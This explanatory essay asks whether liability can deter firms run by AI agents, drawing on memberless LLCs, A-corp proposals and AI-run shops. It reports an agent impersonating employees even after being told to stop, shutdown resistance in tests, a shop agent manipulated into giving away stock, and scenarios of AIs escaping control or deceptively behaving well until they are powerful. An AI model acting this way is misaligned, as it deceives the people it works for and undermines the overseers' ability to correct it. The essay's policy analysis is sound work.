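# Can tort and corporate liability deter a firm run by AI?

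## How liability deters and what an AI-run firm is

Civil liability makes people and companies pay for harm they cause to others. The payment compensates the injured, and the prospect of paying is also supposed to prevent harm by giving people and companies a reason to avoid it, an effect called deterrence. The theory developed around firms managed by humans. In 2025 and 2026, a few small businesses handed most of their decisions to AI agents, software built on a language model that works through long tasks by itself with tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Legal scholars disagree about whether liability still deters harm when such an agent manages the firm.

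### Damages, fines and who owes them

Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a driver hitting a cyclist or a factory letting solvent seep into a neighbour's well. If the victim sues and wins, the court orders the defendant to pay damages, which are meant to restore the victim, as far as money can, to the position they would have been in without the accident. A civil fine goes to the state instead. A regulator or a court imposes it under a statute, and can do so even if the breach injured nobody, as when a firm runs a truck past its inspection date.

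Whether a defendant owes damages depends on the standard the law applies to the activity. Under negligence, defendants pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which applies to activities such as blasting with explosives, they pay for the harm no matter how careful they were.

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they put into the company. If an investor puts in $500,000 and the company then owes an accident victim $10 million, the investor's house and savings are safe. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, points out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), an essay on companies that software controls, that people often misread this rule. It protects owners only in their role as owners,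 so a person who carelessly sets a dangerous system going can still owe damages personally, even if they acted through a company.

An AI agent has no legal personality, so when it causes harm, any claim is against a person or company behind it. The standard American summary of agency law, which Bayern quotes, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program's mistake has the same legal consequences for its user as a faulty machine's would. In 2022 the support chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could book at full price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. As D’Souza recounts in *Principals* (2026), the tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for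 its own actions", and called the submission "remarkable".

### When a precaution pays

The basic rule of deterrence is a comparison of two sums. A firm takes a precaution when it costs less than the payments the firm can expect to avoid by taking it. Expected payments are the size of the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. If a precaution costs *B* a year, lowers the yearly chance of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*, and the firm must pay *D* after an accident, the firm takes it when

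*B* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *D*.

Suppose an AI-run firm transports hazardous goods and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 million in damage. For $30,000 a year, the firm could use better containers and avoid built-up areas, which would cut that chance to 1%.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 2% | 1% |
| Expected damages per year | $200,000 | $100,000 |
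| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $30,000 |
| Expected yearly total | $200,000 | $130,000 |

The precaution costs $30,000 a year and saves $100,000 in expected damages, so a firm that must pay in full takes it and comes out $70,000 ahead. Because the firm pays for all the harm, its own cost-benefit calculation matches the one for everyone affected. If the same precaution cost $150,000, the firm would skip it and budget for the damages, which on this theory would be the right choice.

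The table assumes strict liability, but a negligence rule leads to the same choice. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as skipping a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm times its size. A court using this test would find the firm careless if it did not spend the $30,000. The careless firm would then face $200,000 a year in expected damages (if courts hold it liable for every accident), while a careful firm pays for the precaution and owes no damages. Victims therefore bear the losses from accidents that happen despite the precaution, which the firm would bear under strict liability. A negligence rule also requires the court to decide what reasonable care would have been.

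The result rests on five assumptions, and the example fails if any one of them does.

1. The victim or the regulator can identify a defendant. Software that trades through no company at all is the awkward case. Bayern imagines a delivery-drone program with no legal owner, address or clear physical presence, and suggests that its original designer could be liable for negligence, "if located".
2. The defendant can pay. A firm with far less than $10 million in assets and insurance has correspondingly less to lose from the accident.
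3. The assets stay within reach. Money that the firm has already moved to somebody else when the judgment arrives does the victim no good.
4. The penalty comes often enough and is large enough. If the carrier ended up paying after only one accident in four, the precaution would save it $25,000 a year in expected payments, and at $30,000 it would no longer be worth buying.
5. The decision-maker responds to the penalty. The $100,000 is at first only a figure in the firm's accounts, and it prevents nothing until it changes what the person or program that chooses the routes and containers does.

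Firms with human managers also violate these assumptions, and violate some of them routinely. The first four concern the firm and the legal system around it, and replacing the manager with software could make them easier or harder to satisfy. The last concerns the manager. A human manager may fear losing a bonus, a job or a reputation, but it is unclear what, if anything, would deter an AI agent in the same way.

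### How much the AI decides

Whether AI "runs" a firm is a matter of degree. In many firms AI only advises. It might recommend a safer route for hazardous goods, but a human dispatcher picks the route. With more autonomy, the AI chooses, but a person has to approve the choice before anything happens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept this kind of control in the second phase of its office-shop experiment. As its *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the AI shopkeeper could research suppliers and set prices but had no payment interface, so it always checked with a human before buying.

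At a higher level of autonomy, the AI acts first and people hear about the exceptions. Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, described this in a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*. It said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made art consignment deals and changed staff schedules without prior human approval. It referred broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts to what it called "the Board". With full autonomy, nobody approves anything, and in the extreme case nobody even has the legal power to overrule the software.

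For the debate over deterrence, an AI-run firm is a legal entity whose day-to-day decisions are made by an AI agent, the AI manager, without routine human approval. A firm qualifies if humans deal only with exceptions, but not if a person signs every order. Most such firms would still have an owner, meaning the person or company entitled to the profits. This includes companies under a law that Delaware is considering, which Quinn (2026) explains in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Argentina has its own proposal.

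### A company with no members

Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows the extreme case of an AI-run firm, a company that software controls and nobody owns. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless company in 1986, a corporation that bought back all of its own shares and so came to own itself.

Bayern's procedure uses the limited liability company (LLC), a very flexible American form of business. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets how the company makes decisions. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps.

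1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a given software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the system needs and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The remaining firm can own a house, sign contracts and sue, and no person governs it from the inside. The state can still regulate or dissolve it, and victims can sue it. Bayern notes that the software would need a way to hire a lawyer when a claim arrives, or the firm would lose cases by default. He suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start.

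The argument depends on the last step, because LLC statutes usually require a company with no members to dissolve. The model statute behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states sets the limit at 90 days. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* argues that an operating agreement can change or remove this limit, because the model statute lists the provisions an agreement may not override and the 90-day limit is not among them. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. New York's statute is more explicit, giving a memberless LLC 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". One permissive state would be enough, since American courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal governance.

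The main objector is Matthew Scherer, whose case Bayern reports and answers. Scherer argues that courts would not let the company continue after its last member left. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", which he reads to mean that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers who run the company. More broadly, he argues that a company controlled solely by software is so far from anything the legislators intended that a court would reject a literal reading that allowed it as absurd.

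Bayern replies that a definition is not an operative rule. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for LLCs with no members. The model statute and Virginia's also allow people to form an LLC before it has any members, so that it is ready when somebody needs it. Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by arguing that the question would reach a court late and on particular facts. Suppose the software's LLC bought a house for $350,000, the house is now worth $390,000, and the neighbours have just learned that software runs the company that owns it. Bayern asks what wrong the neighbours have suffered and what the court should do about the sale, such as whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money.

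Bayern seems to have the stronger reading of the statutes' text. His example of shelf companies gives him less support than he needs, because they are dormant and waiting for an owner, a difference he concedes. He is also confident that judges would not reject his reading as absurd, but that is a prediction, and he cites no case in which a court upheld a memberless LLC controlled by software. The outcome might also depend on what the company had done. A court would have more reason to look for a way around the statute if an ownerless carrier of hazardous goods had burned a neighbourhood than if an ownerless company's house had gone up in value.

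Bayern's fallbacks are harder to dismiss because every LLC in them has at least one member, which a court might insist on. A founder can set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the LLC can keep human members who have no practical power. Bayern describes one with 1,000 scattered members, where any change needs 990 votes and 20 members have accepted a small payment to always vote no. Four members friendly to the project would also work if the operating agreement required all four to consent before anyone interfered with the software.

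Other countries may be less permissive. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that, under the prevailing view in Germany, a limited company that loses its last member can survive only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

For deterrence, the lack of an owner matters more than the lack of a human manager. When an ordinary company pays damages, its owners lose money, and they can replace the manager or change the manager's instructions. A truly memberless company has no owners to lose money or step in, so a penalty can affect its conduct only through the software that runs it.

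### Businesses that AI agents have run

The businesses that AI agents have managed are nothing like this. The best documented ones involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup whose profile at the investor Y Combinator advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In each, a conventional company closely backed the AI.

Project Vend began in 2025 as a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a version of Claude called "Claudius" as shopkeeper. It lost money at first, but by December, with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive, it had added machines in New York and London and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic also reported some legal near misses. The two agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large quantity of onions in January until an employee told them that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts. Claudius offered a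 staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom test the system, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic's account does not name a separate company that owned the shop. A customer with a claim would probably have brought it against Anthropic, which hosted the shop, or Andon Labs, which built the system and kept the fridges stocked.

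In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for baristas and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Business had not picked up by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of them running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

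The gloves cost only money, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports a more serious episode. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name. If the office had wanted to penalize someone, the obvious candidate would have been Vectorview AB, which the café's website names as its operating company, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

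Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco the same month. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the agent $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the staff. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had sales but no profit by August, and Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was still losing money in September.

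The dismissal in Stan's headline shows a limit on Luna's autonomy. Luna handled stock and prices, but people stepped in on the decision most likely to end in a lawsuit. Luna wrote in its blog post that it could "technically" fire employees. Yet when a worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

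Andon Market's website nevertheless introduced Luna as the shop's owner, with the words "I'm an AI — and I own this store." The instructions for the first Project Vend shopkeeper, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, similarly described it as "the owner of a vending machine". Neither statement had any legal effect. Andon Labs holds the lease on Union Street and employs everyone who works there, so a customer who slipped on the floor or a worker with a wage claim would sue Andon Labs, which would pay any judgment.

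## The view that an AI-run firm can be deterred if it owns assets

Some scholars think liability can deter an AI-run firm much as it deters any other firm, provided the firm owns assets that a court can take. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make the fullest case for this view in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. They start from the problem that a court can't penalize an AI agent until somebody works out which agent caused the harm.

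### Which AI did it

In their opening story, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from another company, and sends out cheap open-source agents to look at nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the user because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Even the number of AI agents involved is unclear, because the assistant and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen.

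"Thin" identification connects an AI's act to a human. It resembles the checks banks make on their customers, and it lets a court ask whether someone set the agent up carelessly or used it to do harm. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself. It requires sorting models, running copies and helper agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

Thick identification is much harder. An AI agent has no body that distinguishes it from others. It can copy itself, work alongside models from several companies, receive an update halfway through a job, or exist for only a few minutes. Nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers that make up its model, so observers have to infer those goals from its behaviour. Two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

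A sanction on the wrong agent deters nothing. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never change what Betty does. But suppose the twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's misdeeds and give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. A court would have to punish only the wrongdoer to deter indifferent twins, but both twins to deter cooperating ones. The penalty therefore has to fall on every agent that shares the wrongdoer's goals, and with AI it is not obvious which agents those are.

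Some evidence suggests that the answer differs between models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. Some models resisted more when the prompt told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models treat their copies as an extension of themselves. Fining one copy of such a model would be like fining one of the cooperating twins.

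### How an A-corp would work

The A-corp is meant to make both kinds of identification possible without anyone having to settle what an AI agent is. Humans would register the company and disclose that they own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. An A-corp would therefore always have an owner, unlike Bayern's memberless LLC. In other respects it would have the ordinary legal powers of a company.

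The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret piece of data that works as a signature. Every corporate act would need a digital certificate made with that key. An AI with the full key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue tokens, which are narrower permissions that expire or that it can withdraw. In the router story, one copy of the assistant might get a token to inspect the network settings without changing them, and another a token to approve purchases of up to $100. The model from the other company could only read the settings.

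A public registry would store the matching public keys, so a bank or a supplier could check in a fraction of a second whether an agent was authorized to make a deal. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way. Investigators could also use the signatures to trace an act to a token, then to the master key, the company and its owner.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid paying for what an employee did by showing that the employee acted outside the scope of the job. An A-corp could not use this defence for a helper agent's actions, because the law would recognize no actor below the company. If the manager gave broad permissions to the wrong agent, the company would be liable for what that agent did.

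### Why the manager would take care

The registry and the certificate provide thin identification. Arbel and colleagues rely on the company's property for thick identification and for deterrence.

1. An AI agent has goals, in the limited sense that its behaviour tends to bring about some outcome and that it tries another route when one fails.
2. Almost any goal takes resources. An agent that manages a warehouse needs stock and the money to reorder. Every agent also needs compute, meaning time on the chips that run it.
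3. The A-corp holds those resources, because the law gives an AI outside an A-corp no way to own money or enforce a contract.
4. If the A-corp injures someone, a court orders it to pay damages from the same resources.
5. Paying would set back the manager's goal, so a competent manager takes precautions that cost less than the damages they are likely to save.

Arbel and colleagues call the second step the resource constraint thesis. AI safety researchers have long worried that agents will try to acquire money and computing power whatever their goals are. Under this thesis, the same tendency gives courts leverage, because they can take away what the agent needs.

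The argument does not require the manager to respect the law. Suppose the manager of the hazardous-goods carrier aims to deliver as many loads as possible and has no interest in safety. On average, the better containers leave the firm $70,000 more a year for trucks and fuel, so the manager buys them to make more deliveries.

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can deter AI agents even if the agents lack the pain and fear that make penalties work on people. They use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. In their view, an agent need not dread losing its money, as long as it can recognize that it will fail without money and tends to choose actions that make failure less likely. They have built an online simulation in which sceptics can change the legal payoffs and watch how language models respond. Their focus on behaviour is right, because the fifth step is a prediction about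 behaviour that experiments can test.

The argument also depends on whose money pays the damages. If a customer won damages over an accident in Luna's San Francisco shop, Andon Labs would pay, and Luna would have less to spend only if Andon Labs chose to take the award out of the shop's budget. If the shop were an A-corp, the award would come directly out of the money the manager uses to restock the shelves.

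### Incentives and selection

A penalty on an A-corp would still fail to deter it if the company were made up of agents with conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues expect two mechanisms to prevent this.

An agent that receives the full key can spend everything the company has, and the manager would have no legal recourse against it. The manager therefore has good reason to share the key only with agents it is confident have the same goals. Suppose one copy of a model is booking its user a flight to Istanbul, and another copy, with a different prompt, is trying to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second look up cars to the airport but not buy any tickets. The second may accept because it can achieve nothing without a company's resources. A manager could also reward a helper with different goals by letting it use a little of the company's compute for its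 own purposes.

Managers will make mistakes, which selection is supposed to deal with. For example, if two agents with rival goals both get the full key, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the company soon runs out of money and compute and can no longer act. The companies that last have agents that work toward the same goals. Meanwhile, developers improve their models, and users learn which ones manage companies well.

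The authors think human businesses became coherent in the same way, and the comparison is partly reasonable. But no A-corp exists, so the argument describes where a mature market would end up but not how long that would take. Selection for coherence also doesn't ensure good behaviour. A company whose agents all agree on a fraudulent scheme is coherent, and only the threat of damages gives it a reason to stop.

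### Why not just hold the owner liable

This proposal would keep liability for humans, but Arbel and colleagues think that is far from enough. Some owners will be abroad, dead, unable to pay or impossible to find. The deeper problem is that an owner often cannot know what the agent will do. The agent's goals come from its training data, two kinds of further training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and its situation, and no person controls all of these. There would be little point in using an agent if the owner had to check every decision.

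Arbel and colleagues compare the situation with a murder by a Wal-Mart employee. Making Wal-Mart pay makes sense if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it. But it would be perverse if the law could reach only Wal-Mart, because the employee knows about the plan and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. They want the law to be able to reach an AI agent directly too.

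Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability for the owners of an A-corp. Courts could still hold owners personally liable for their own carelessness, for fraud, or for leaving the company with too little capital. Arbel and colleagues think that personal liability would deter nothing, and might be unfair, where an owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. They add that limited liability would encourage people to use the new form, but they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need.

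The proposal would eventually make A-corps mandatory for AI agents that take public-facing actions. Many businesses would ask agents to register even without a law, because they want somebody to sue if a deal goes wrong. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to ask. Some agents will also present false credentials, some buyers prefer anonymity because they are buying illegal goods, and others would rather not check who they are dealing with. So the law would require agents to register and businesses to check. Penalties might include joint liability for businesses that fail to check. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

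The two proposals are in some tension, because compulsory registration removes the need to offer limited liability as an incentive to register. The case for keeping limited liability then depends on the claim that owners can do little about the harms in question, and critics of the proposal disagree most about that claim.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Two of the three authors, Salib and Goldstein, had already argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs need property before penalties can affect them. They consider violent conflict between humans and AIs whose goals differ from ours, and limit the argument to AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but cannot count on it. Under current law such an AI is property, and its owner has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it after discovering that its goals differ. They model the situation as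 a game in which an "attack" by humans includes shutting the AIs down.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AIs with damages or punishment does not help, because they already expect the worst that humans can do to them. The economist George Stigler similarly pointed out that an offender who already faces the death penalty cannot be threatened with anything worse.

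Salib and Goldstein reject a legal right not to be deleted as a remedy because whatever it gives the AIs, it takes from humans, who would be tempted to withdraw it later. Whether such a right could bring peace also depends on the exact payoffs. If the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right can bring peace.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims. In their model, an enforceable trade is worth 3 to each side. The two sides can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that once AIs have wealth and a future to protect, penalties can deter them as they deter people and corporations.

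The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just raise the number of trades required, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and peace is never the better choice. With these payoffs, the discount must stay below 0.06% per trade. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that expects a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shut down after every trade. The payoffs are only illustrative, and AIs that traded thousands of times a day might well meet the condition, but the result still depends on the AIs expecting a long future.

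An A-corp would give an AI less to lose than these rights would, because a human owns the company. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let the AI use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. If the AI's only goal is the company's profit, no salary is necessary. Otherwise, the strength of the deterrent depends partly on how generous the owner is.

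### A target for damages

The entrepreneur John Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, make a simpler argument for the state's planned Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that giving an autonomous system a legal form creates a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. They think a ban would probably fail and that, without a legal home in the United States, the business would move offshore or to anonymous systems that no court can reach. Nay has a commercial interest in the plan as founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the AIC framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee that decides which companies may take part.

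Plaintiffs would have a defendant to sue, but it might be unable to pay, even though the proposal would require the owner to keep the company adequately funded. The prospect of paying also might not change what the AI manager does.

Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not come forward to satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggests similar treatment for an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. A court could seize the AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

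Seizing that capital could compensate a victim, but it is less clear from the comparison with ships that it would also deter. Arresting a ship puts pressure on the owner, who wants it back, and an AI whose owner has died has no such person behind it. Its conduct would change only if the software itself responded to the risk of losing its capital, so the proposal also needs the resource argument.

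### Short-lived goals, escape and slow selection

The resource argument assumes that the AI manager will still need the money when the court takes it. But a lawsuit can last for years, and the manager's goal might be to complete one shipment or to earn as much as possible by the end of the quarter. Damages paid after the shipment is complete or the quarter has ended cannot interfere with that goal.

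Arbel and colleagues do not discuss this case directly, but their remarks on shutdown suggest a reply. The A-corp outlives the agents inside it, as do its property and commitments. Arbel and colleagues expect companies whose agents care about the company's survival to outperform the others, making such agents more common, and they suggest that developers could train AIs on the results of a whole A-corp. Short-lived helpers would matter less, because a manager with a longer view could restrict what they may do. This reply works well for the helpers but less well for the manager, whose goal depends partly on the owner's instructions, since an owner can ask for quick results. The owner would still lose money when the judgment came, but Arbel and colleagues consider this ordinary deterrence of owners insufficient.

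A manager might also expect to avoid paying damages, and then even a cheap precaution may not be worth buying. Proponents propose to make avoiding payment harder through signed records, a public registry, and a duty on businesses to refuse unregistered agents. An AI that copied itself outside its company would have trouble buying compute because it couldn't offer the seller an enforceable contract.

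These measures work best for transactions, in which somebody checks the certificate. But an agent can commit many torts, such as breaking into a network or crashing a drone into a roof, without showing anyone a certificate. Under the rule that Arbel and colleagues propose, an act without a certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's. Read literally, that rule gives a manager a reason to do its most harmful acts without one. The rule could be fixed, for instance by holding the company liable for anything its equipment or agents do. A duty to register would also make acts without a certificate illegal, but investigators would still have to trace them to someone. Arbel and colleagues promise an answer to evasion by switching identities, but their section on objections does not contain one.

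Selection works slowly when accidents are rare. Imagine 100 carriers that all skip the $30,000 annual precaution and run a 2% risk of an accident each year. After ten years, about 82 of them will have had no accident, and each of those will have saved $300,000. Careful competitors would have had less money to grow with throughout that decade. Proponents of this view can fairly reply that care is supposed to come from managers who foresee the damages, and that selection only removes firms whose managers fail to. But managers are most likely to misjudge rare and severe accidents, and in those cases selection acts only after somebody has been hurt.

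The difficulty is greatest when one act could do enormous harm. The section on objections also lacks a promised reply on catastrophic one-off harms, but it does consider an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. Arbel and colleagues say that A-corps would bring the AI's wealth into the open, where courts could confiscate it, and would make lawful business more attractive. They add that other A-corps that profit from legal order would have a reason to help stop a rogue AI, but they accept that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone. All of these safeguards need time to work, and an AI planning a single decisive act would have a reason to keep its company profitable and law-abiding until then.

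## The view that only liable people can be deterred

Other scholars doubt that taking an AI-run firm's money would restrain it enough. They think deterrence works on people, so the law should ensure that a person can be held liable whenever software manages a company. They disagree about who that person should be.

### Companies with no human controller

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, replied to Bayern's proposal for companies without members. The paper calls a company an algorithmic entity if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation and no human can still modify the algorithm. The memberless LLC fits this definition, but most AI-run firms would not. Andon Market, for example, has a human controller because Andon Labs can still change Luna's instructions.

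Bayern saw little extra danger in such companies, since software with one willing human helper can already do almost everything a company can. LoPucki thinks the helper makes a large difference. Nearly every human has something they would refuse to do, but software has only the limits that somebody gave it. A government can also threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure. A company run by software is also much easier to copy. The controller of a human-run company has to either trust another person to run the copy or run both companies, and running both gives a court a reason to treat them as one.

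LoPucki expects these companies to have their greatest advantage in crime. An algorithm could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it would struggle to spend the money because it couldn't lease an office, open a bank account or have goods delivered. It could pose as a human, but that is fraud and somebody might expose it, whereas registering a company is legal and takes an hour in some places.

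LoPucki's strongest claim is that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, as opposed to a particular means of reaching them. That may be true, but accident law rarely needs to change a firm's goals. The hazardous-goods carrier can keep its goal of making deliveries as long as it buys the better containers. LoPucki also accepts that an algorithmic entity risks the resources it puts into a plan, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to take those resources. The claim about goals is much more convincing for a company that somebody set up to do harm.

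Some founders would have that purpose. LoPucki lists terrorism among the possible motives, along with curiosity, benefiting a person or cause, and the wish to keep influencing the world after death. Another motive is to avoid liability. A founder could tell the software to maximize returns, then give up control of it and later deny having intended any crime it committed. Prosecutors might be able to charge the founder only with the lesser offense of recklessly launching it.

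### Why a ban might fail

Bayern thinks legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked memberless companies, but LoPucki thinks the market for company registrations makes such reforms close to impossible. Governments earn money by registering companies, and in 2004 the fees and taxes came to about 27% of Delaware's budget. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it registered still governs its internal affairs. A state that banned control by software would therefore lose registrations to states that allowed it.

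LoPucki tested how much human involvement Delaware required by forming a corporation called BA 230. Its founding document said that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and in August 2017 still listed the company as in good standing. The test shows that the registry did not insist on a human director, but not what a court would do if somebody sued the company and challenged the arrangement.

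After registering, a company can also change its home jurisdiction without moving its operations, and its software can run wherever there is a server. European law protects some of this freedom. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company, even though the company did no business in Britain and its founders were avoiding Denmark's minimum capital rules.

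An algorithmic entity could also survive a ban by keeping copies in several jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities, and says that an entity with a copy in each would expect to survive in one. That is an average, and if the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%. With fifty jurisdictions it would be over 99%, so a ban that most of the world adopts could still fail. But governments influence each other, and a wave of bans after a disaster would leave fewer refuges than this calculation suggests.

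Competition for company registrations is a serious obstacle to rules about who may run a company, but a smaller one to damages claims against a company with trucks and depots in the country. The law of the place where a company is registered mainly covers internal matters, such as who manages it and what it must disclose about its owners. If a carrier registered abroad burned down a neighbourhood in Ohio, an Ohio court would normally apply Ohio's accident law. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever property a company keeps in its territory. A company that exists only online has much less to seize.

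Governments also have trouble enforcing a ban if they do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki reports an experiment by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up anonymous companies. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. If a registry has no information about who controls a company, officials cannot use it to identify companies that no human controls.

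LoPucki was pessimistic about reform in the United States and cited a forecast that gave an earlier disclosure bill a 1% chance of passing. He was partly right. In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

LoPucki considers four changes necessary: disclosure, direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, and an automated international system for tracing money in real time.

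### Machine corporations

In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper from December 2026, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a similar case against what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Much of their paper argues that current AI systems do not deserve the rights of people, but they also oppose giving AI the legal position of a company. Hoel gives one reason in a post, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026): companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that ran a company could use them all.

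*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports the argument that an M-corp has no one to imprison, so the worst it can face is a fine or dissolution. It can therefore break a rule whenever it expects the profit to exceed the fine. A competitor run by humans must also consider that somebody might go to prison.

Suppose breaking a safety rule earns $1 million, the fine is $5 million, and regulators catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is $500,000, so an M-corp that cares only about profit breaks the rule. With a $12 million fine, the expected fine would be $1.2 million, and the same M-corp would comply. A company that always follows this calculation is easier to deter than most, provided the law can set a large enough fine and collect it. Having no one to imprison matters most when the company cannot pay such a fine or the statute caps it too low.

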